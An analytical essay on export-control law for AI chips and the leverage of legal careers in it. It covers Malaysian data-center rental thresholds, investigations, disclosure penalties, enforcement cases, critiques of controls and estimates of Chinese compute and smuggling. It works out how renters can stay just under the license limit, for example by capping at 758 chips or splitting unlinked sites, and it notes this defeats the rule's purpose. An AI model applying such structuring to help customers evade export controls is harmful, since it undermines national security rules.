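*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia drew RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. The Malaysian government has told data centers to comply with American AI chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), so many operators there now need an American lawyer.

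Suppose one of them, owned by Malaysians, has 2,000 H100s in Johor. Since December 1 it has rented 700 to a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. It wants to know whether this is legal and how large the contract can get.

The most powerful version of the H100 has a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives 758.05, so 758 chips fall just under the limit and 759 exceed it. The customer's 700 chips come to about 11.1 million TPP, and the operator doesn't need a license for the rental. Small changes in the facts would alter the calculation:

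| Changed fact | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer rents 800 chips | 12.7 million TPP; license needed |
| It rents 400 chips at each of two sites that share workloads | The sites are linked, so they count as 800 chips; license needed |
| It rents 400 chips at each of two sites that share nothing | Two counts of 6.3 million; no license needed |
| It rents 800 of the slower plug-in H100 cards | 9.7 million; no license needed |
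| It rents 350 B200s | 12.6 million; license needed |
| A Malaysian reseller rents 800 chips and sublets them to the customer | Indirect access; license needed |
| It uses all 800 chips to recommend products in an online shop | Excluded; no license needed |
| Its headquarters and parent are in Singapore, and Chinese investors own 30% | Probably no license needed for 800 chips, unless the Chinese investors really control it |

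The last row takes the most work. The control depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a minority Chinese stake alone doesn't trigger it. But BIS expects data centers to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If founders run a company from Shenzhen but lease a small office in Singapore, a lawyer shouldn't accept the lease as proof that the company is headquartered in Singapore.

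The operator also wants to buy 1,000 more H100s. Its supplier needs a license for those whatever the size of the rental, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. BIS will presumably ask about the Chinese customer when it reviews the application, so keeping the rental at 758 chips doesn't avoid government scrutiny.

#### Where lawyers can disagree

Suppose the operator takes on a second Chinese customer, unconnected to the first, which also rents 700 chips. Together the two customers have 22 million TPP. In its preamble, BIS refers both to significant computing power for "an entity" and to significant computing power for "companies". A lawyer who wants to help the operator can argue that each customer has its own limit. But the words "aggregate" and "companies" suggest that the limit covers all customers combined, so a cautious lawyer would add the two together.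 If dozens of operators treat the limit as separate for each customer, Chinese companies could rent several times as much computing power from the same data centers.

Another difficulty is that TPP measures a chip's speed, not how much work it does over time. On a literal reading, a customer that rents 1,500 chips for one 12-hour night a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 chips all year doesn't, even though it gets seven times as many chip-hours.

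Lawyers also disagree about whether past deployments were legal. The law firm Wiley relies on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions to conclude, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, that American controls didn't stop data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. But BIS says in the new rule that some earlier deployments needed a license, a position Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable." If BIS is right, an operator that applies for a license now may be describing an old violation in its application.

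This matters most to operators covered by the 90-day provision. If the Johor rental had begun in 2025 with 900 chips, the operator would have to obtain a license by February 17, not just apply for one. BIS can take 90 days to process an application, so an operator that applies on December 5 might not get an answer until March 5. The penalty for missing the deadline is also unclear, because BIS warns only that data centers that miss it will "face future export restrictions." The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a new rental can be a transfer even if nobody moves a chip. Continuing an old rental doesn't change the end use or the end user. One lawyer could therefore conclude that the operator risks only its future supply, while another would treat the deadline as binding.

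Most firms would probably tell this client to apply for a license now and, if none has arrived, cut the customer to 758 chips before February 17. An operator that follows this advice loses the rent on 142 chips but avoids the argument. One that can't risk another interruption in its chip supply might drop the customer altogether.

### How firms' comments affect the next version

A firm that finds these problems can write to BIS about them for a named client or for a trade association that doesn't want to expose any single member. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. A company can mark business secrets as confidential, but it must also file a public version of its comment.

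A useful comment proposes specific wording. If "linked" is vague, a lawyer might suggest that two sites count as linked when the connection between them is fast enough to train one model across both. She would need an engineer to specify that speed. This definition would exempt ordinary companies that copy backups between buildings but still cover the use BIS worries about. A definition based on whether the operator intends to combine the sites would be easier to satisfy and much easier to abuse.

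The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes adopts what companies ask for. In January 2025 it changed the rules for chip foundries "in response to requests from the public" for more due diligence procedures, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This is good evidence that companies affect the text of the rules, but not that lawyers supplied the ideas. The November 2026 rule reversed some of these gains. If a chip's designer is in a country that needs a license for advanced chips, the foundry now has fewer ways to show that the chip isn't meant for a data center.

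Comments may also have less influence now. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), Commerce is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. If so, a firm is less likely to change the next rule, but its private interpretation of the current one matters more because clients have fewer chances to ask BIS directly.

### How an internal investigation works

Law firms also do much of the work that follows a suspected violation. Government investigations can start with a check on an end user, a shipment detained at a port, or a whistleblower, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The company may soon receive subpoenas, requests to interview its staff, and demands to copy its computers. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%, with several million dollars set aside for chip enforcement, so more companies should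 expect investigations.

A company is better off finding a possible export violation before the government does. Suppose an American reseller sold $10 million of H100 servers to a company in Singapore in 2024. A former salesman now says everyone on the team knew the buyer belonged to a group in Shenzhen, which would mean the sale needed a license.

The firm first tells the reseller to stop deliveries to the buyer and suspend any automatic deletion of emails. Junior lawyers then collect contracts, shipping records, chat messages and payment records, and search them for the buyer's name, its parent's name and any nicknames the sales team used. This is most of what they do in an investigation, and it can take months. If some records are in China, Chinese law may bar the reseller from giving them to American authorities without Beijing's permission.

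Partners interview employees last, once they have documents to confront them with. They begin each interview by explaining that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company may give the government whatever the employee tells them. An employee who might face charges needs a separate lawyer. The firm then reports to the board on what happened, which sales needed licenses and who knew. Clients like to hire former prosecutors for this work. Two who worked on export controls at Justice and Commerce are opening their own firm in Washington, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*.

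### Whether to report a violation

A company generally has no duty to tell BIS about its own past violation, but BIS reduces the penalty for companies that do. To qualify, the company needs senior management to authorize the disclosure, and BIS has to receive it before the government learns the same facts from someone else and starts to investigate. The company usually sends a short notice first and a full account within 180 days. Minor paperwork errors need only a brief report.

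For a large sale, the legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction. Under the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, officials start from a lower figure, which depends on two questions: whether the company reported the violation, and whether the case is "egregious," a judgment based mainly on how deliberate and harmful the conduct was. For the reseller's $10 million sale, the starting penalties are:

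| | Company reported it | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $5 million | Up to the transaction value: $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $10 million | Up to the legal maximum: $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for things like cooperation, past violations and the quality of the company's compliance program. Since 2024 it has also treated a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as a reason to raise the penalty.

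A client will want to know how likely BIS is to find out. BIS has historically closed most disclosures with a warning letter or no action. If the chance of that here is 70%, and the chance of a $5 million fine is 30%, reporting costs an expected $1.5 million in fines plus perhaps $1 million in extra legal fees. If the reseller stays silent and BIS would treat the case as egregious, the expected fine is $20 million times the chance of discovery. Reporting is cheaper if that chance exceeds 12.5%, which it probably does because a former salesman is already talking.

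Reporting may not be worthwhile for a small violation. If the reseller had shipped a $20,000 part under the wrong code, the fine after reporting would start at no more than $10,000, and an investigation thorough enough for a full disclosure could cost several times that. Many clients would correct the code and record what happened without reporting it. The choice is harder for a client with a plausible argument that it never needed a license, such as one that sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary during the disputed year before May 2026. Reporting the sale as a violation would weaken that argument and might lead BIS to ask about the client's other sales.

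The reseller also risks more than fines. General Prohibition 10 forbids it to service or repair the servers once it knows that someone exported them illegally, unless BIS gives permission. If it stays silent, it therefore has to either break its support contract without explaining why or knowingly commit a new violation. If the salesman is right, the original sale may also have been a crime. A company that promptly reports a possible crime to the Justice Department, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can usually avoid prosecution, unless there are serious aggravating facts. Telling only BIS generally doesn't qualify a company for that treatment.

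#### Cadence and Applied Materials

Two recent settlements show what companies pay when they don't get credit for reporting.

Cadence Design Systems, the California company that agreed to the $140 million settlement of July 2025, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. According to the Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary sold these tools to China's National University of Defense Technology for several years after BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2015. They used an alias for the university, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias when writing in English and to name the university only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees in China also hid the real customer from Cadence's export compliance staff.

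Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It forfeited about $45 million, roughly the value of the sales, and BIS set a civil penalty of about $95 million. BIS counted the criminal fine of about $72 million toward that penalty. Cadence received some credit for cooperating but none for voluntary disclosure.

Lawyers look for evidence like this email in an internal investigation. An English-language search for only the names on the Entity List would have missed it, which is one reason firms need lawyers who read Chinese.

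The Applied Materials case involved chipmaking machines. BIS put SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on the Entity List in December 2020. According to BIS, Applied then sent ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon to change its electrical properties, from Massachusetts to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped them to SMIC without a license. The shipments were worth about $126 million. In February 2026, Applied and the subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice that amount. Under the penalty guidelines, the base penalty for a company that reports a violation is at most half the maximum, even in an egregious case, so Applied apparently got no credit for disclosure. Applied said the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without taking action.

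With full disclosure credit, the penalty for the same shipments would have started at no more than $126 million. Few legal fees could exceed the difference.

### What professional duties forbid

The usual objection to firm work is that clients pay for advice on how to stay just inside the rules. The legal profession allows such advice, within limits. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer can't advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may explain the consequences of any plan, even an illegal one, and help the client test the meaning of a rule in good faith.

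In practice, the ban on helping clients commit crimes also covers most export violations that would otherwise be only civil. An export violation is a crime only if it is willful, but once a lawyer has told her client that a sale needs a license, making the sale without one is willful, and she can't help with it. If the client insists on using her work for the sale, she has to withdraw.

The lawyer also can't make false statements to BIS, so she can't sign a license application that names the wrong end user. A 2023 change to the model rules, which each state can choose whether to adopt, requires lawyers to look into the facts of a matter before accepting it and to keep assessing them afterward. A lawyer who advises the Johor operator shouldn't ignore signs that its supposedly Malaysian reseller has Chinese owners.

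A lawyer at a firm usually can't warn the government about a client's plans. Confidentiality rules generally allow her to reveal them only in narrow cases, such as to prevent likely death or serious injury. A contract to rent chips to a prohibited user will rarely qualify. If the client ignores her advice and moves to another firm, BIS may never learn of the contract.

### When narrow advice spreads computing power

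Lawful advice can still defeat a rule's purpose. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months, so a Chinese company can train a serious model without exceeding the limit. It can also rent 758 chips from each of ten unconnected operators to get 7,580 chips for running models, although training a single model across ten sites would be much harder.

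A firm that teaches every client to stop at 758 chips, and to separate any linked sites, makes this pattern more common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* already calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. Arrangements that satisfy a limit only on paper also have a precedent. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that under the 2022 rule, manufacturers could market chips with "configurable" connection speeds that someone could change after the sale. A network connection between two data centers is just as easy to turn back on. A lawyer who approves separating two sites should ask who can reconnect them and whether the logs would show it.

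The effect of her advice depends on what the client would have done otherwise. If the Johor operator was renting out 900 chips and would have carried on, advice to rent out no more than 758 takes 142 chips away from the customer. If the operator had been ready to drop the customer out of caution, the same advice lets the customer keep 758 chips it would have lost. Very strict advice can also backfire, because an operator told it must give up all Chinese business may look for a lawyer with a looser reading of the rules, and the customer may move to a data center that keeps no records.

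A lawyer at a firm has some room to push in the other direction. The model rules of professional conduct let her raise moral and political considerations along with the law, and she can recommend safeguards. Morrison Foerster recommends that data centers log who used their systems, when and from where, and write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. An operator that does this can discover that a customer is reselling computing power and suspend that customer's access. A firm can also turn away clients whose whole business depends on staying just below the limit, but a senior partner usually makes that decision, and a junior associate who objects may only be able to ask for different work.

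## The case that these careers have little leverage

When a lawyer persuades the operator in Johor to stop at 758 chips, she assumes that the limit does some good and that lawyers had a real part in setting it. Critics doubt one or the other. They make four separate arguments, which don't add up to a single case because they disagree about what is wrong:

| Argument | What its holder wants from the controls | What it counts against |
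|---|---|---|
| Controls push China to build its own chips and cost American firms the market | Looser controls | Writing or enforcing strict rules |
| Presidents and cabinet secretaries settle the large questions | Could be looser or stricter | Drafting and licensing jobs below the political level |
| Controls justified by rivalry with China speed up a race | Looser controls, or a different reason for them | Tightening the rules on China |
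| Controls affect who has frontier AI, not whether it is safe | Could be looser or stricter | Any of these jobs, for someone whose aim is safety |

Only the argument about presidents directly supports the claim that a lawyer's work changes little. The arguments about Chinese chips and about a race both depend on controls having large, harmful effects. If controls do have such effects, the lawyers who tighten them may have plenty of leverage but be using it badly.

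### Nvidia's argument that controls help Huawei

Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). He has since put the share at zero and said the policy has "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

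In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion. He reasons that if American companies can't serve it, Chinese buyers have to use Chinese chips, and the chipmakers can spend the revenue on better ones. In remarks prepared for a House interview on December 1, 2026, he said restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this to 5G phone networks and warned against letting the United States "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China," according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

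AI software written for one company's chips takes work to move to another's, so developers tend to stay with the chips they started on. Huang says he wants "developers working on the American tech stack," a remark that Big Technology calls the strongest part of his interview. He argues that as their models spread to other countries, American hardware will be the best place to run them. If Chinese developers write for Huawei's chips instead, a company in Brazil that adopts a Chinese model will have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too.

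In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz assumes that Huang is promoting his company's interests and warns readers not to take his account at face value. But Nvidia made a claim similar to Huang's in a 2025 stock filing, where a misleading statement can cost the company money. According to Fortune (2025), the filing said that Nvidia might be "foreclosed" from China's data center market if it couldn't design a competitive chip that Washington would approve. The most prominent opponent of Huang's view also has an interest in the outcome. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and he said in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

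Huang's argument counts against a job only if American controls are what keeps Nvidia out of China, and if Chinese chipmakers gain more from a protected market than Chinese AI developers lose by going without Nvidia's chips. Beijing's own policy may be much of the reason Nvidia is kept out, since Nvidia says Chinese restrictions left it unable to sell all the H200s that its licenses covered. Even if both conditions hold, the argument is a reason to avoid only some jobs in the field, and it makes others look better, such as working for Nvidia or helping BIS write looser license policies.

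### The argument that politicians decide and lawyers write it down

More people assume that these careers have little leverage than argue for it. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's sales to China that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang agreed that the government is responsible, saying in his written testimony that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). For example, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and BIS issued its rule the next month (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

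Warren's and Huang's arguments can be extended in a few steps to a conclusion about lawyers, though neither of them draws it. Most of the computing power at stake depends on a handful of decisions, such as whether Chinese companies may buy H200s at all. Presidents and cabinet secretaries make those decisions, often for reasons of trade or diplomacy that lawyers don't control. The remaining questions, about definitions and license conditions, affect comparatively few chips. A lawyer at BIS therefore spends most of her time turning someone else's decision into regulatory text, and another competent lawyer would produce much the same text.

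The argument is weakest on the remaining questions. For example, the November 2026 limit on remote computing could apply to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. The choice could matter a great deal, and no president is likely to have thought about it. Lawyers may also influence the large decisions earlier, when they tell a cabinet secretary which options are legal. The argument counts against a drafting job only if such details affect little computing power and political leaders would have chosen the same policy whatever their lawyers advised.

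This doesn't imply that the controls are bad. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Someone who wants the same thing and thinks politicians decide everything important could work for a senator or seek a political appointment.

The argument also greatly weakens Huang's. If the rules will be the same whoever drafts them, a junior lawyer who thinks they help Huawei does little harm by taking the job.

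### The argument that controls feed a race

In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong call the "AI race" a misnomer and compare the situation to a stag hunt. In this game theory problem, two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, so they end up with hares only if they don't trust each other.

An example with made-up numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose each country gets 4 if both keep an agreement to develop AI carefully, 3 if it races, whatever the other does, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from holding back and 3 from racing, so it should hold back only if *p* is above 75%. Anything that makes China more suspicious of the United States, such as a rule meant to keep Chinese companies behind, could push *p*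 below 75% and start a race that neither side wanted.

An essay in Lawfare, which responds to Amodei's case for tighter chip controls, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology is. If both countries get transformative AI at around the same time, neither can suddenly dominate the other, and the balance of power survives. Chip controls are meant to make the contest less close.

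Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States and China are already level in the AI race. In an April 2026 *New York Times* essay (summarized in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, 2026), he argues that Washington should work with Beijing on safety because it can't stop China's progress. He points out that Chinese firms were getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad, which BIS has since restricted. Support for controls is common in the AI safety community, but alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether easing them was really bad for humanity. He said the arguments he had seen from people he respects "just don't make sense," though he wasn't at all confident in his own view.

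The damage may extend beyond China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the rivalry, and that both still resist parts of the controls. An agreement on AI would probably need both countries' help, since they make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.

If these writers are right, a lawyer who closes a gap in the China rules does harm by making an agreement less likely. This would be true only if the controls were an important cause of the mistrust, so that loosening them would bring an agreement closer, and that would be hard to show. Scott told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," which is the sort of language these writers fear. But Huang, who wants to sell more chips to China, also told the senators that America "must win the global AI competition." Politicians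 and executives would keep talking about a race even if the controls were lifted.

#### Whether falling behind makes China more willing to agree

Supporters of controls reply that China will accept limits only if it is losing the race, because a country that expects to win has no reason to call it off. In their view, giving up the American lead in chips before negotiations start would waste the best thing Washington has to offer.

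Nuclear history gives some support to each side. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal, which fits the *Lawfare* essay. But in 1983 the United States began deploying shorter-range missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on them. It later returned, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate that whole class of missiles.

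The reply that a lead helps in bargaining also depends on American leaders wanting to bargain. They would have to be willing to trade some of the lead away, and a lawyer at BIS can't make them do that.

#### Whether the same tools could verify an agreement

The best reply is that an agreement would need inspectors, and export lawyers already work on most of what the inspectors would have to know. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out in 2023 how such inspections might go:

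1. Chips in large data centers occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps detailed records of each large training run.
3. Inspectors take a sample of the fingerprints and repeat short stretches of the training, to check that the records are true.
4. Governments track who owns advanced chips, so that nobody can train a model on a hidden stock.

Export law already provides much of the fourth step. A license can require a buyer to report where its chips are and admit inspectors to count them, and know-your-customer checks identify the people using them. The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to chips in third countries. In the stag hunt above, if inspections raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 60% to 90%, the expected value of holding back would rise from 2.4 to 3.6, compared with 3 for racing.

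The law for the other steps barely exists. In 2023, the compute researcher Lennart Heim discussed building safety mechanisms into chips and who would have legal authority over computing power after a disaster on the podcast of the career nonprofit 80,000 Hours (*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). A lawyer who has spent years on chip licenses would be well placed to work on the question of legal authority.

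But the United States can use licenses to verify only what happens on chips under its jurisdiction. If Huang is right that the controls are moving Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, the controls are also shrinking the share of China's computing power that a license condition could cover. China would surely want to inspect American data centers in return, but export law gives BIS no power to open them to Chinese inspectors, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The existing tools could therefore do perhaps half of the job, and less as China makes more of its own chips.

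### The argument that controlling access is not safety

According to Silicon Ranch's newsletter essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, American safety researchers support export controls because they reason that everyone wants to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, that the spread of AI increases this risk, and that controls slow the spread, so everyone should support them. The essay calls this "folly" because it leaves out who gets to "hold the keys." That might be the United States alone, the United States and China, or a group of Western democracies, and people outside the chosen group have little reason to feel safer.

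A further objection is that the license requirements for chips don't depend on whether the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities or could shut one down. An American company can install 100,000 H100s in a Texas data center and train any model it wants without an export license. Warren treats AI regulation and chip exports as separate issues. She told the hearing that she wants to rein in "unlimited development" of AI in the next Congress, then asked for agreement on chips for China "no matter your view of AI regulation generally."

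A lawyer could do excellent work for twenty years and keep every advanced chip out of China without making the most dangerous American model any safer. How much this counts against the job depends on what worries her. If she fears that the Chinese military will use American chips to build weapons, safety mostly means controlling access. But if she fears that developers will lose control of their own systems, chip licensing reduces the risk only from developers who can't get a license. She would probably do more good by writing testing requirements for American developers, if she can get that work.

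The main reply is that controls give American developers more time. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* judges that controls have, on balance, slowed China's progress in catching up, but are "only postponing the inevitable." A delay is still valuable if American developers use it to be more careful, since a company with a rival a few weeks behind may feel that it can't take another month for testing. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. If that is right, developers could be careful with or without the extra time, but they need a law that makes them do it.

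Supporters can also point out that whoever controls access can attach conditions to it. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for model weights, for example, required secure storage. BIS could set similar conditions on testing, and a foreign buyer would have trouble challenging them because courts rarely review BIS rules. But the conditions would not apply to an American developer training its models in the United States.

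## Whether the controls change who has AI computing power

Every claim about leverage in this field assumes that export controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have. That assumption could be false if smugglers, foreign data centers and Chinese chip factories supply whatever the controls block, or if American companies would lead anyway because they spend more.

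The estimates below mostly use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A B200 counts as a little more than two, and an H20 as about 0.15. Many of the estimates come from one research organization, Epoch AI, so a single wrong assumption could affect several of them.

### How much computing power China has

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch used customs records and domestic production data, so these shares measure where chips went, regardless of who owns them.

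Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates from company disclosures and analysts' sales figures that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. The 5% roughly matches what China bought legally or made itself, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would add 660,000, for a total of about 1.9 million, or 8% to 9% of the world's stock. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million that year.

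Older figures gave China a larger share of AI computing power. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the United States at 75%, China at 15% and the European Union at less than 5%, citing Epoch and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data on AI computer clusters cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. The customs method is probably more reliable, because China hides its data centers better than its imports.

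Even the largest Chinese sites look small by American standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, but Huawei's chips are much slower. Epoch AI converts Huawei's output to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, with an upper bound of 6%. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis, using a different method and deliberately high assumptions of two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, put Huawei at 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in those years.

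These figures leave out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, so they understate what China can make. But those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, so their output partly replaces Huawei's.

Epoch estimated Huawei's production by working out how many chips its memory supply could support:

| Huawei chips expected in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|
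| 750,000 | Slower memory, which China can make in quantity |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its export in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory to use, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028 would raise the figure to only 11%.

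This is the best evidence that any of the controls work. Controls on lithography machines also keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from matching TSMC's most advanced processes. A factory needs years of spare parts and servicing for its lithography machines, so a smuggled machine is much less useful than a smuggled chip. Lawyers who work on chipmaking equipment and memory may therefore be enforcing more effective rules than those who work on finished chips.

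It also weakens Jensen Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei by protecting its home market. If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, more orders won't produce more chips for the next few years. Huang could reply that the orders still pay for research, and that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips help it fix its software. Epoch accepts that this could happen but says it has barely started. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia.

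A Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but the company's published plans don't support him very well. Its current Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100.

### Legal sales to China since January 2026

The January 2026 rule on H200s could have changed this. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so a million of them would provide as much computing power as a million H100s. That is more than Huawei will make in 2026, and more than half of what China had at the end of 2025.

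Actual sales appear to have been a tiny fraction of that. Nvidia shipped some H200s and then stopped. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, it said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, and it assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes this to conflicting demands from the two governments. American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, but Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so a company that obeys both has almost no use for the chip.

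If Beijing changed its mind, the American license conditions would matter a great deal.

The controls made legal computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and got only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. The servers in the largest smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Even at double that price on the black market, a smuggled chip gave the buyer more than twice as much arithmetic per dollar as an H20. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory made it good at running trained models, but the price gap helps explain why smuggling grew.

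### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The largest gap in the evidence concerns rented chips. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show who uses a chip, and its smuggling estimate excludes data centers outside China. BIS had little reason to collect rental figures because it didn't restrict large rentals to Chinese companies until November 2026.

The national shares put a rough limit on how much computing power Chinese companies could gain by renting chips abroad. If 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, 18% is elsewhere. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of that 18%, their usable share would rise from 10% to about 14.5%. They can also rent chips in American data centers, which would add more. Chinese developers could therefore have half again as much computing power as the chips in China provide, and nobody outside the cloud companies would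 know.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate of how many chips were smuggled to China. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It combined several kinds of evidence to estimate that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China during 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended that work to 2025.

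Epoch's newer estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market dealers in China by how much each one sells. This is possible because reselling these chips isn't illegal there and dealers advertise.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
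|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resales | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among these estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

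The diversion method's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and no evidence about chips establishes that share. Epoch's middle assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, about 160,000 at 80%, and 1.3 million at 10%.

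Two cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. No court has yet decided how many chips reached China in either case.

Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price of the Super Micro servers, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. National trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port, but this gap is unusually large.

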